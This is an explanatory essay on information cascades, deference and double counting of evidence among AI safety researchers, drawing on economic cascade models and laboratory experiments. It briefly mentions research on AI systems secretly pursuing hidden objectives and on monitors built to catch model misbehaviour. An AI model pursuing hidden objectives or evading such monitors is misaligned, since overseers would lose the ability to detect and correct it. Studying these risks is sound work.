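# Information cascades and deference to a few leading voices among AI safety researchers

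## Deference, independence and why the difference matters

Deference means adopting someone else's view instead of keeping or forming one's own. Every field depends on it, since nobody can check everything, but it makes expert agreement harder to interpret. Many people in AI safety hold similar opinions about what is dangerous and what might help. Some formed those opinions by weighing the evidence, while others adopted them from a prominent colleague, an organisation or a popular forum post. An outsider who sees only the agreement cannot tell how many people are in each group.

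Suppose five researchers face a yes-or-no question, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on more capable systems. Each answers such questions correctly 70% of the time, whichever answer is true. Before anyone speaks, an outsider thinks yes and no are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. A researcher is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, times as likely to say yes when the true answer is yes as when it is no. Using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, the outsider multiplies the odds by that ratio after hearing one yes. If all five say yes independently, meaning that one researcher's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's, whatever the true answer, the outsider multiplies by the ratio five times. The odds become (0.7/0.3)^5, or about 69 to 1, which is a probability of 98.6%.

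If only one of the five thought about the question and the other four copied the answer, the result is very different. A copier would have said yes after the first researcher's yes whether or not it was correct, so the copied answer has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds where they were. The probability stays at 70%. In both cases the outsider sees five raised hands. Mixed cases fall in between:

| Researchers among the five who judged for themselves | Odds in favour of yes | Probability of yes |
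|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 5.4 to 1 | 84.5% |
| 3 | 12.7 to 1 | 92.7% |
| 4 | 29.6 to 1 | 96.7% |
| 5 | 69.2 to 1 | 98.6% |

Copying can nevertheless be sensible for each person who does it, even though it can make the group's agreement less informative. Suppose one of the five is right 90% of the time and the other four are right 70% of the time. Anyone who copies the best judge goes from 70% to 90% accuracy. But five independent answers of yes would have given the outsider 99.6% confidence, while the same five answers give only 90% if the other four copied the best judge.

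### Independent impressions and double counting

An independent impression is what a person would believe from the evidence and arguments alone, before adjusting for what others think. Members of the AI safety community often call it an "inside view". An all-things-considered belief also takes other people's opinions into account. A researcher can learn from a colleague and still have an independent impression. If she reads his argument, checks the steps and finds them sound, his reasons become part of her evidence. She defers only when she adjusts her belief simply because he believes the conclusion.

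The term came out of a blog discussion in 2008, according to the EA Forum's reference entry *Independent impression*. A commenter named Rolf Nelson complained that there was no accepted word for the opinion a person holds before factoring in everyone else's. Hal Finney asked readers for suggestions, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed "independent impression". A year later, Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk recommended that people keep these impressions separate from their beliefs. The economist Robin Hanson liked the proposal but doubted that the line was sharp. He gave the example of one person who looked up a fact in an encyclopedia last week and another who vaguely remembers doing so long ago, where it is unclear which has an impression and which a belief. Hanson had a point, because almost any impression in a technical field rests partly on results the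 person has taken on trust, so independence comes in degrees and depends on the question.

The distinction matters most when people report their views to one another. *Share Impressions Before Credences* (2018), a short introduction to the idea, warns that people who adjust their views to others' before speaking can bias the discussion. Suppose Alice has evidence that makes her 70% confident of yes. Bea has no evidence of her own, trusts Alice, and so also reports 70%. A listener who treats the two reports as independent multiplies the odds and gets 84.5%, although the evidence supports only 70%. Treating reports that share a source as separate evidence is called double counting, and here it happens even though neither speaker has said anything false.

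The error grows with longer chains. *Dangers of deference*, a September 2022 essay, points out that people who defer to one another may count the same original evidence three or four times. This repetition amplifies information cascades, in which people rationally act on what others did, regardless of their own evidence. The essay adds that people whose beliefs are mistakenly correlated also act alike and so leave many worthwhile possibilities unexplored, which the calculation does not account for.

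In 2022, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician active in effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good), distinguished deferring to someone's knowledge from deferring to their authority. Cotton-Barratt calls it epistemic deferring when a patient follows a doctor's advice because the doctor probably knows better. An employee who installs a fire alarm because the boss or the law requires it is deferring to authority. She may think the alarm unnecessary, so her compliance is not evidence that it is needed. Large projects depend on such compliance because a team cannot build anything if every member follows a separate plan.

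In a research organisation, it is easy to confuse working on the assumption that a method is promising with believing that it is. A manager who sets a team's direction usually also knows more about it than the junior staff do, so a newcomer can slide from the assumption to the belief. Concern for status also gives juniors a reason to present an adopted view as their own, because senior people tend to be pleased when juniors reach similar views independently and see it as a sign of good judgment.

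Cotton-Barratt warns about deference that others do not notice. When a whole group openly relies on one expert report, everyone can see that there is one source. But if people do not say whether they are deferring, the group loses track of how many of them reached a view independently, and nobody is in a position to correct the mistake. The person who first held the view may also have changed her mind while those who deferred to her go on repeating it.

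### The field and the places where its opinion forms

Much of AI safety concerns alignment, roughly the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three ideals of alignment. Some researchers call a system aligned if it reliably does the tasks its users and developers set. Others ask whether its use worsens undesirable social trends, such as misinformation or inequality. A third group, whose use of the phrase "AI alignment" is the oldest and dates from around 2016, fears that a future system more capable than people could pursue goals of its own and escape human control. These ideals can conflict. Training a model to make fewer factual errors makes it more reliable, but someone worried about loss of control may object that it makes the model more capable without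 making it safer. So even if researchers sincerely and unanimously announced that alignment was solved, we would still need to ask which sense they meant. The third sense matters most for what follows.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and says effective altruism heavily influenced its course. The field is still small: *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. These rough figures come from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output. One commenter noticed that earlier estimates had all needed upward revision, and suspected that the true number was 50% higher or even double.

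Much of the argument takes place in public on three linked websites. LessWrong is a general discussion site focused on reasoning and AI, the Alignment Forum is a more specialised site for alignment research, and the EA Forum is for effective altruists. Some of the most influential researchers work at AI companies, chiefly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, where much of the discussion stays internal. Others work at universities, at government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, or at non-profits such as Redwood Research and METR. Newcomers often enter through mentoring programmes such as MATS, in which established researchers supervise them. Senior people are scarce, so a few mentors introduce many of the newcomers to the field's problems and to its usual opinions about them.

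Money comes from even fewer places. The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest that counts somewhat differently, lists eleven funders. By its figures, Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 72% of the 2025 total and will supply about 56% of the money expected for 2026, though many of the entries are guesses and some of the money is listed twice. A researcher whose salary depends on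 one organisation has a reason to know what its staff believe, and the staff can choose to fund people who already agree with them, though none of this proves that grantees copy their funder's opinions.

### Why opinion carries unusual weight

In many sciences it would matter less whether researchers had copied their opinions from one another, because experiments would eventually show which opinions were right. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, without good evidence for it, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) uses this example to explain why mistakes in alignment research are harder to correct. Researchers can't safely give a very capable system the chance to do serious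 damage and see whether it does, so they have to study substitutes such as tests of honesty, weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave, and measurements of a model's internal workings. They must then judge what the results imply for the very capable system, and experts can reasonably disagree about that. If they are too optimistic, the first clear evidence of their mistake may be a disaster.

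The same evidence therefore supports very different conclusions. Jan Leike, who leads the alignment science team at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". He pointed, among other things, to automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke misbehaviour in another. Anthropic's newer models had behaved markedly better in these audits than those of six months before. Two months earlier, his colleague Evan Hubinger had argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that researchers had so far met only the easy versions of the problems, since people could still read what the models did and recognise a fault. He added that researchers had little evidence to rule out a much harder problem ahead. The two differ partly in emphasis, since Leike also calls the alignment of systems beyond human understanding unsolved.

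Opinions differ more widely elsewhere. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, a journalist's survey of opinion, reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is at the other end of the range.

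Transformer's survey also shows why counting names doesn't give the number of independent judgments. Leike, Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research all say in it that the real difficulty begins with systems more capable than people. But Hubinger adapted his post from a document for an internal Anthropic audience, and he thanks nineteen people for discussions and comments, including Leike and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. All three may well have reached the conclusion separately, and talking to colleagues is an ordinary part of research.

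Written research has the same difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI research agents, each with evidence that the next system is not secretly pursuing a hidden objective. Someone who treats the papers as independent will conclude that the risk is low. But if all ten assume the same theory of how such systems behave, and the theory is wrong, they are all unreliable for the same reason, even though none was copied from another. Human researchers share assumptions and biases too. Opinion can also enter a safety assessment directly, as Bowkis and colleagues note, citing a staff survey in Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Opus 4.6.

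The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, to last until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The statement does not define how anyone would establish such a consensus, and the obvious method is to ask researchers and count. Suppose that all 600 or so technical researchers sign a declaration that alignment is solved, and that each would be right 70% of the time when judging alone. If they had judged independently, their unanimity would leave practically no doubt. If all their opinions came from five people who had judged independently, the declaration would justify 98.6% confidence, and if they came from one person, 70%. A minister deciding whether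 to lift the ban would need to know how many independent judgments the declaration represented, and she could not learn that from the list of signatures.

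## How an information cascade starts and why it can settle on the wrong answer

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that people who reason correctly and want only to be right may still ignore their own evidence and repeat what a few early people chose, and that this choice is often wrong. Banerjee (1992) independently reached much the same conclusion in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021; published version 2024), reviews three decades of results on the idea.

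### The first three choices

The simplest version of the model has two possible answers, yes and no, which are equally likely to be true at the start. Each person has one private signal, a piece of evidence that points to the true answer with probability p. This probability is more than one half and the same for everyone, and errors in different people's signals are independent. People choose yes or no one after another, in an order they all know. Each person sees all the earlier choices but none of the earlier signals.

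Suppose the question is again whether a safety technique will keep working on more capable systems, and each researcher has run one private experiment that gives the right answer 70% of the time. Ann answers first. She has only her own result to go on, so she reports it, and everyone who hears her answer can infer it. Suppose she says yes. If Bob's experiment also indicates yes, he says yes. If it indicates no, the two results cancel because they are equally reliable, and he tosses a coin.

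Carol has now heard yes twice. She knows that Ann's experiment came out yes and that Bob's probably did, though he may have got a no and tossed a coin. If the true answer is yes, the chance of hearing yes twice is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15) = 0.595, where 0.15 is the chance that Bob's experiment misleads him and the coin then lands on yes. If the true answer is no, the chance is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.195. Dividing the first by the second gives odds of about 3.05 to 1 in favour of yes, before Carol considers her own experiment. If her experiment indicates no, she divides those odds by 2.33, which leaves 1.31 to 1, or a 57% probability of yes. So she says yes whichever result she gets.

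Since Carol says yes in either case, her choice reveals nothing about her experiment, and Dan, who comes fourth, can see that. He has heard yes three times but knows no more than Carol did, so he also says yes whatever his experiment indicates. Everybody after him does the same, in what is called an information cascade.

If Ann and Bob had disagreed, Carol would have inferred that their experiments pointed in opposite directions, and she would have been in the same position as Ann. Each person's choice therefore depends on her own signal and on the lead, which is the difference between the number of people who have said yes and the number who have said no. With no lead, she follows her signal. With a lead of one, she follows her signal if it agrees with the lead and tosses a coin if it doesn't. A lead of two in either direction starts a cascade.

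That usually happens early. The first two people choose differently with probability p(1 − p), which is 0.21 when p is 0.7, so a cascade has begun after two people with probability 0.79. After ten people the probability is 99.96%. If the truth is yes, the first pair starts a correct cascade with probability p(p + 1)/2, and whenever a pair splits, the next pair has the same chance. Summing over all the pairs gives the formula that Bikhchandani and colleagues published in 1992:

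P(correct cascade) = p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

For p = 0.7 the result is about 0.753. Roughly one cascade in four is wrong, although nobody in it has reasoned badly.

The review by Bikhchandani and colleagues compares this group with one in which everybody can also see the earlier signals. There the evidence keeps accumulating, and the group eventually settles on the right answer. With 25 experiments of 70% accuracy, the majority is right about 98% of the time, and with 100 it is wrong less than once in ten thousand. Seeing only choices raises accuracy from 70% to 75.3%, which is 18% of the possible gain. The review shows that this share stays below one half however accurate the signals are. It is smallest when they are weak, which is when people most need to pool what they know:

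| Accuracy of each signal (p) | Cascade begun after two people | Cascade correct | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 75% | 56.6% | 4% |
| 0.60 | 76% | 63.2% | 8% |
| 0.70 | 79% | 75.3% | 18% |
| 0.80 | 84% | 85.7% | 29% |
| 0.90 | 91% | 94.0% | 40% |

If 600 researchers had signed a declaration one after another in this way, and the first two had agreed, their unanimity would give an outsider odds of only 3.05 to 1 that they were right, about the same as 1.3 independent judgments would give.

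### A leading voice who is only slightly better

So far everyone's evidence has been equally good. Suppose instead that Ann's experiment is right 71% of the time, everyone else's is right 70% of the time, and they all know it. Ann is then a leading voice, or what economists call a fashion leader. If she says yes and Bob's experiment indicates no, her answer gives him odds of 2.45 to 1 for yes, and his own result gives 2.33 to 1 for no. Combined, the odds are 1.05 to 1 for yes. Bob therefore does best by agreeing with Ann whatever his own result, and he no longer needs to flip a coin. Because his choice reveals nothing about his result, Carol faces the same calculation, and the cascade has begun with the second person.

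Everyone is now right exactly when Ann is, so the group's accuracy falls from 75.3% to 71%. If Ann had instead been slightly less accurate than the others, at 69%, Bob would have trusted his own experiment whenever it conflicted with her choice. Both choices would then have revealed evidence, and people late in the sequence would have been right about 80% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved in 1992 that, in general, everyone after the second person is better off if the first person's evidence is slightly less accurate than the others', rather than slightly more accurate.

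A good leader can still help the group. If the others are right 70% of the time, the group gains from having Ann speak first whenever she is right more than 75.3% of the time. It does worse if her advantage is smaller than that, or exists only in her reputation. If people believe that Ann is right 71% of the time but the true figure is 65%, they all follow her, and each of them is right only 65% of the time. In AI safety, it would be hard to detect that people had overestimated someone's accuracy, because no researcher has a record of correct predictions about systems more capable than people.

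The same calculation applies to a first public result. If, before Ann speaks, a laboratory publishes an experiment slightly more accurate than anyone's private one, even Ann follows it, and the group never learns anything from its members' own evidence. A much more accurate result would help everyone. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore doubted in 1992 that health authorities should always hurry to publish weak findings, such as early reports that oat bran lowered cholesterol.

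Some overconfidence can help the group. Suppose all the experiments are again equally accurate, but Bob slightly overrates his own and follows it whenever it conflicts with Ann's choice. A better-calibrated person would toss a coin. A careful onlooker can then infer both results from the first two choices, and the accuracy of later people rises from 75.3% to about 81%. The review draws this point from a paper by Bernardo and Welch on overconfident entrepreneurs. In a research field, a few people who trust their own judgment more than they should may help their colleagues, though often to their own detriment.

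#### Who should speak first

The review by Bikhchandani and colleagues reports that judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, voted in inverse order of seniority, and that some present-day courts, including those of the US Navy, have similar rules. In Herbert Danby's translation of *Tractate Sanhedrin* (1919), the ancient rule applies only to capital cases, which 23 judges tried. In those cases the judges "sitting at the side" gave their opinions first, while in others the court asked the eldest first.

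If the most respected judge speaks last, she cannot start a cascade, but the junior judges still can. In the model, a senior judge with 71% accuracy who speaks third will go along with two juniors who agree with each other, even against her own evidence. Only a judge whose accuracy exceeds 75.3% will follow her own evidence at that point and break the cascade if it is wrong. According to the review, cascades still tend to form quickly when people speak in order of increasing accuracy, unless each later speaker knows more than all the earlier ones combined.

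Banerjee considered a stronger remedy, which is to keep the first several people from seeing one another's choices and then let everyone else see all of those choices. In the binary model, if 25 researchers choose independently and the 26th sees what they chose, she is right about 98% of the time. The 25 early researchers do worse, since each has only her own evidence to go on.

### Early accidents and small shocks

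Because the first choices influence later ones so strongly, the same evidence can produce opposite outcomes. If four experiments come out yes, yes, no, no, in that order, everyone says yes, but if they come out no, no, yes, yes, everyone says no. Economists call this path dependence. Banerjee gives an extreme example in which 100 people choose between two restaurants, A and B. They all start out believing there is a 51% chance that A is better. Ninety-nine then receive evidence favouring B, and one receives evidence favouring A. That one person happens to choose first and picks A. The second person's evidence cancels the first person's, so she falls back on the starting belief and also picks A. Everyone else does the same, and B stays empty although nearly all the evidence favours it.

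In 1992, Bikhchandani and colleagues used medicine as a source of real cases that look like this. Doctors removed the tonsils of millions of children over several decades, although no controlled study supported the routine operation. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, the operation was six times as common in New England as in Sweden. In England in 1938, some regions had half the national rate and others had three times that rate, and the only explanation anyone found was a difference in medical opinion. The pattern fits cascades that began separately in different places, but it doesn't prove that they occurred, since doctors may also have learned the habit from the same teachers or feared criticism for departing from it. The same paper suggests that scientific theories can spread this way, because even physicists cannot check the evidence for every major theory, and that a theory's success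 is therefore likely to depend partly on the reputation of its early supporters.

A cascade that has lasted for years can also end quickly. The odds in favour of yes were 3.05 to 1 when Carol spoke, and they are still 3.05 to 1 after a thousand more people have said yes, because none of those people revealed their own evidence. Suppose someone then publishes an experiment that indicates no. The next person will consult her own evidence if the result brings the odds below 2.33 to 1, and an accuracy of 57% is enough to do that. One public result can therefore break an agreement among a thousand people, even if it is weaker than the private experiment each of them has. If the cascade began with a leading voice of 71% accuracy, a result of 52% accuracy would be enough.

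Economists call this property fragility. When a cascade breaks, people begin to act on their own evidence again, which may well lead them back to the same answer. But occasional public evidence makes the final answer much more reliable. In 1992, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated this effect for 1,000 people whose signals are each right 75% of the time. With no public evidence, the thousandth person has an 81% chance of being in a correct cascade. That chance rises to 86% if, on average, one extra signal of the same quality becomes public along the way, and to 98% if ten do.

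A cascade can sometimes break without new evidence. In another of their examples, the signals have an accuracy of 0.9, and after 100 people have chosen there is a 10% chance that the truth is drawn afresh. Half of these draws leave the right answer unchanged, so it changes with a probability of only 5%. Yet the group's behaviour reverses with a probability of more than 9%, because the possibility of a change is enough to make the next person follow her own evidence. In AI safety, each new generation of models raises a similar possibility, since a technique that worked on the last generation may fail on the next. However, a cascade is less sensitive to such doubts when signals are weak. With an accuracy of 0.7, the chance of a fresh draw would have to exceed about 21% before anyone followed her own evidence again.

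### When cascades fail to form

In the binary model, people can say only yes or no. Carol would have made the same choice whether she thought the probability of yes was 57% or 88%, so nobody could tell which she believed. If she had announced the probability itself, a listener could have worked out the result of her experiment. In their review, Bikhchandani and colleagues describe the general point in terms of how responsive people's actions are to their evidence. When even a small difference in a person's evidence changes what she does, others can keep learning from her, and no cascade forms.

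Banerjee's own model shows that a wide choice of options isn't enough. In it, people look for the single correct point on a line, and anyone who misses it gets nothing, however close she comes. Each person has a signal with probability α, and the signal is correct with probability β. A person without a signal copies someone who appears to have one. Once two people have chosen the same point, everybody after them chooses it too, except a person whose own signal matches another point that someone has already picked. However large the population, the probability that nobody ever finds the correct point is

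(1 − α)(1 − β) / (1 − α(1 − β))

If half the people have signals and the signals are right 70% of the time, the probability is 18%. If the signals are right only 30% of the time, it is 54%. If everyone had chosen without looking at the others, somebody in a large population would almost certainly have found the right point.

Banerjee contrasts this with a task in which people estimate an average one after another and lose more the further they are from it. Slightly different evidence leads to a slightly different estimate, so each estimate reveals the evidence behind it, and the estimates converge on the truth. He also considered an extra reward for the first person to find the right answer, which he thought a fair description of academic life. The reward makes people resist a larger crowd, but they still follow one that is large enough unless the reward is very high.

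Adding a few intermediate options can make matters worse. In the review's example, people answer 0 (no), 0.5 (maybe) or 1 (yes), and their penalty is the square of their distance from the truth. A person who is 70% confident in yes expects a penalty of 0.3 if she answers yes and 0.25 if she answers maybe. So she answers maybe, as she would have if her evidence had pointed the other way. Everyone after her does the same, so the group learns nothing. With five evenly spaced options, she would answer 0.75, which reveals her evidence, and the group's typical error falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2. Even a fine scale can fail when evidence is very weak. A person who is 51% confident will still pick the middle of 49 options.

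#### Probabilities and research agendas

Many AI safety researchers publish probabilities, such as the probability of human extinction from AI, but each also has to decide where to work, which in practice usually means choosing one research agenda. Suppose ten researchers are deciding between an agenda that studies the internal workings of models and one that builds monitors to catch misbehaviour. Each has run an experiment that identifies the better agenda with 70% accuracy. Seven of the experiments favour internal workings and three favour monitors. If the researchers announce their exact probabilities in turn, the tenth will be about 97% confident that studying internal workings is better. If they announce only which agenda they are joining, and the first two happen to be researchers whose experiments favour monitors, all ten will build monitors.

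A newcomer who counts the people working on each agenda therefore learns less than one who reads their estimates of its chances of success. The difference may be large, because a researcher who gives her agenda a 55% chance of being the better one still spends all her time on it. Funders can reveal more of what they believe because they can divide their money. Banerjee similarly observes that investors' choices would reveal more if they could vary the size of their investments.

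People round the probabilities they publish, and a cautious researcher with weak evidence may say 50%. A listener can recover the evidence behind a number only if she knows whom the speaker had already heard and how far he had adjusted his view to theirs. Otherwise she may count the same evidence twice, as the listener did with Alice and Bea.

Researchers also explain their reasons to each other, which people in the binary model cannot do. Anyone who reads a colleague's paper and checks the experiment sees the signal itself, and a field where everyone did this would resemble the group that settles on the right answer. This is the best reason to doubt that a whole research community is in a cascade. It is a weaker reason where checking takes weeks of work, or where much of the evidence stays inside companies and outsiders see only what the companies decide to do.

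#### How strong the evidence can be

*Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) shows that whether a group can stay wrong forever also depends on whether there is a limit to how strong private evidence can be. Suppose that no researcher can ever have evidence that moves the odds by more than a factor of three. Once earlier choices have pushed the odds above 3 to 1, nobody's evidence can outweigh them, and if those choices were wrong, the group stays wrong. Economists call evidence with such a limit a bounded signal. Signals are unbounded if, for any odds, there is some chance that a person will have evidence strong enough to overturn them. A wrong agreement then cannot last forever, because someone with strong enough evidence will eventually go against it, and others will understand why.

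Smith and Sørensen had already shown in a 1996 draft that a herd, in which everyone acts alike from some point on, can form without a cascade. When private signals are bounded but vary widely in strength, a herd may settle on the wrong answer even though each member would have broken from it given unusually strong evidence of her own. Such evidence becomes too rare to correct the group, so the herd looks the same as a cascade to an outsider.

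Even with unbounded signals, learning may be so slow that nobody could tell it from no learning at all, and in practice no one can distinguish very rare decisive evidence from evidence that never comes. According to the review, if private evidence takes even a little effort or money to obtain, people eventually stop gathering it, and learning then stops whether signals are bounded or not. This may be the most serious problem for AI safety, because an independent assessment of an alignment technique can take months, and a newcomer who expects to agree with the field anyway has little reason to carry one out. Researchers are also unlikely to get overwhelming evidence in advance while they have to rely on substitutes for the very capable systems they are worried about. Such evidence might come from a mathematical guarantee that a technique works or a serious accident showing that it doesn't.

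In their published paper, Smith and Sørensen let people want different things, and find that a group may never settle on one option. People of each kind go on splitting between two options, and nobody can learn anything further from their choices, a condition the economists call confounded learning. Something like it could occur in AI safety, where researchers who disagree about what alignment means may choose the same agenda for different reasons, so that others can learn little about the evidence from their choice. *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* also notes that the neat division between bounded and unbounded signals holds only when there are two possible truths. With more than two, whether a group learns depends on both what its members want and what they know.

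### Agreement that people enforce

People may also agree because disagreeing would leave them worse off. In 1992 Bikhchandani and colleagues listed several other sources of uniform behaviour. A group may punish those who deviate, its members may like to conform, or each may gain directly when others make the same choice, as drivers do when everyone keeps to the same side of the road. A researcher who joins a popular agenda gains directly because colleagues, software and reviewers are already in place. Concern for reputation can also lead people to agree. Banerjee contrasts his model with one by Scharfstein and Stein, in which managers imitate one another to convince someone else that they are competent. A junior researcher who hides her doubts from a prospective employer is in the same position.

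People in a cascade say what they believe, though on very little evidence, whereas people under enforced conformity may say something they don't believe. A cascade with a thousand followers is no sturdier than one with three, but punishment and the rewards of coordination usually grow as more people join. If a modest public result contradicts the consensus, people in a cascade should begin to act on their own evidence again, while people who fear for their reputations may privately change their minds and go on saying the same thing. Outsiders may be able to use this difference to tell the two apart.

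Agreement enforced by sanctions can also collapse suddenly. The economist Timur Kuran, whom the 1992 paper cites as an exception, studied people who hide their opposition to a government. Once they believe the government will fall, more of them dare to speak, and this persuades others. So a sudden change of opinion doesn't prove that a field was in a cascade. But the cascade model gives no reason to expect enforced agreement to collapse after every small piece of bad news.

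In practice the causes mix, as they did in the Sanhedrin. *Whose Opinion Is It Really?*, a commentary from the Jewish Theological Seminary, quotes two classical explanations of the rule that junior judges speak first in capital cases. According to Maimonides, the law would forbid the others to contradict the senior judge if he spoke first. Israel Lifschitz thought they would be too embarrassed to contradict him. Both explanations concern judges who still hold a different opinion but keep it to themselves. New evidence about the case would do little to make such judges speak up, but letting them speak first might be enough.

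## What experiments find when people can see others' choices and votes

The cascade model assumes that people reason perfectly and know that others do too. Economists test how real people behave by recreating the situation in the laboratory with urns and coloured balls. They know exactly what evidence each participant had, so they can tell when someone ignored it.

### Guessing the urn

In Anderson and Holt's *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), groups of six students guessed which of two urns had been chosen at random for each round. Both urns held two kinds of ball, with one kind making up two-thirds of the first urn and the other kind two-thirds of the second. The students took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back and announce their guess. Each student heard the earlier guesses but did not see the earlier draws, and earned money for a correct guess.

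Cascades formed in about 70% of the rounds where the early draws made one possible, and some settled on the wrong urn. For draws this accurate, the formula from the binary model predicts that 29% of cascades will be wrong if people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced, and 20% if they follow their own draw instead.

A cascade in the data doesn't prove that anyone reasoned as the model assumes. *Informational cascades in the laboratory* (Huck and Oechssler, 1999) reports an experiment in which the rule "follow your own signal" explained the results much better than correct probabilistic reasoning did. The two are easy to confuse because they usually lead to the same choice. They differ only when someone's ball contradicts a clear lead in the earlier choices, and in Anderson and Holt's data people in that position went against the cascade more than a quarter of the time.

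With only six people in a sequence, such rebellions had little time to have an effect. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007) therefore used much longer sequences in *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* and concluded that cascades are "ephemeral". According to the 2004 working paper by Goeree and colleagues, students at Caltech and UCLA guessed in sequences of 20 or 40, with balls that pointed to the right urn either five or six times in nine. They earned $1 for a correct guess and 10 cents for a wrong one. A cascade began in all 322 sequences. In theory it should have lasted to the end of each, but it did so in only 25.

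| Accuracy of each ball | People in the sequence | Sequences | Sequences with an unbroken cascade | Average number of cascades | Broken wrong cascades followed by a correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 20 | 116 | 5 | 3.5 | 22.7% |
| 56% | 40 | 56 | 0 | 7.5 | 11.0% |
| 67% | 20 | 90 | 12 | 3.0 | 30.5% |
| 67% | 40 | 60 | 8 | 3.7 | 20.0% |

Of the people who broke a cascade, 84% had drawn a ball that contradicted it, so the people who came next could learn from their choices. To explain the pattern, Goeree and colleagues assume that people make mistakes, and do so more often when they have less to lose. Someone whose ball contradicts the cascade has less to lose by leaving it than someone whose ball agrees with it, so she leaves more often. In their model, every choice reveals a little about the evidence behind it, and people in a long enough sequence will eventually find the truth.

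This correction was slow. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was correct about 21% of the time, so the group usually returned to the same wrong answer. Groups switched from a correct cascade to a wrong one less than 6% of the time after a break. Cascades also broke much less often when the evidence was better. In one extra session, where each ball indicated the correct answer 75% of the time and each sequence had 20 decisions, 28 of the 30 sequences had an unbroken cascade.

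Because people sometimes break cascades, a long run of agreement gives an outsider some evidence that the cascade is correct. Suppose people break a cascade 25% of the time when their own ball contradicts it and 5% of the time when it agrees, which is roughly what Anderson and Holt's students did. If each ball is accurate two-thirds of the time, a new person will follow a correct cascade 88.3% of the time and a wrong one 81.7% of the time. Each follower therefore multiplies the odds that the cascade is correct by 1.08, and 30 followers in a row multiply them by about 10.5. In the model of perfect reasoners, those 30 people would add no evidence. Three or four people judging independently would provide as much evidence as the 30 followers.

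When a long list of researchers all agree, the later names may therefore add some evidence, but only if those who privately disagree sometimes say so, as the students did at the cost of a few cents. The later names would add less if people became more reluctant to break a cascade the longer it had lasted, as the model of Goeree and colleagues predicts.

### Do people copy too much or too little?

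In these experiments, people mostly copy others too little. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled data from 13 of the experiments and looked at situations where participants would have earned more by following others than by following their own signal. In most of these situations, participants followed their own signal. The average participant went against it only when the odds that it was wrong were higher than 2 to 1, although anything better than even odds would have justified doing so.

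Part of this gap came from the method. Weizsäcker calculated the odds in each situation by estimating the signals' accuracy from the draws that occurred, and such estimates can be far off when there are few draws. Participants knew the true accuracy because the experimenters had told them. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, repeated the analysis with the true values on 30,683 decisions by 2,948 participants. They found that people began to follow others at odds of about 1.6 to 1. When following others was best, participants did so 60% of the time, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis. When following their own signal was best, they did so 92% of the time. Their mistakes cost them fairly little money, since they still earned 87% of the possible amount in the first situation and 93% in the second.

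The bias towards one's own evidence therefore seems real but modest, like the slight overconfidence with which Bob helped his colleagues. The experiments give little reason to assume that AI safety researchers share it. A participant draws the ball herself and knows exactly how reliable it is, whereas a newcomer to alignment has to weigh her own vague impression against the opinion of somebody she admires, and nobody can tell her how reliable either is. She could easily give her own impression too little weight. Professional experience doesn't remove the problem either. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention an experiment in which professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade also followed other people's wrong choices against their own signals.

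People are much worse at noticing when several choices rest on the same evidence. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which participants chose four at a time, after seeing the choices of earlier groups. Everyone in the second group has seen the first group's choices, so someone in the third group who counts all eight choices is double counting the first group's evidence. To avoid this, she has to subtract the repeated evidence, and may have to treat an early choice of yes as a reason to say no. Participants hardly ever did this. On average, they would have done much better by ignoring everyone else and following their own signals.

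These participants made the same mistake as the listener did with Alice and Bea, even though they had money at stake and knew who had seen whose choices. Readers of a research forum usually don't know that.

#### When everyone has the same evidence

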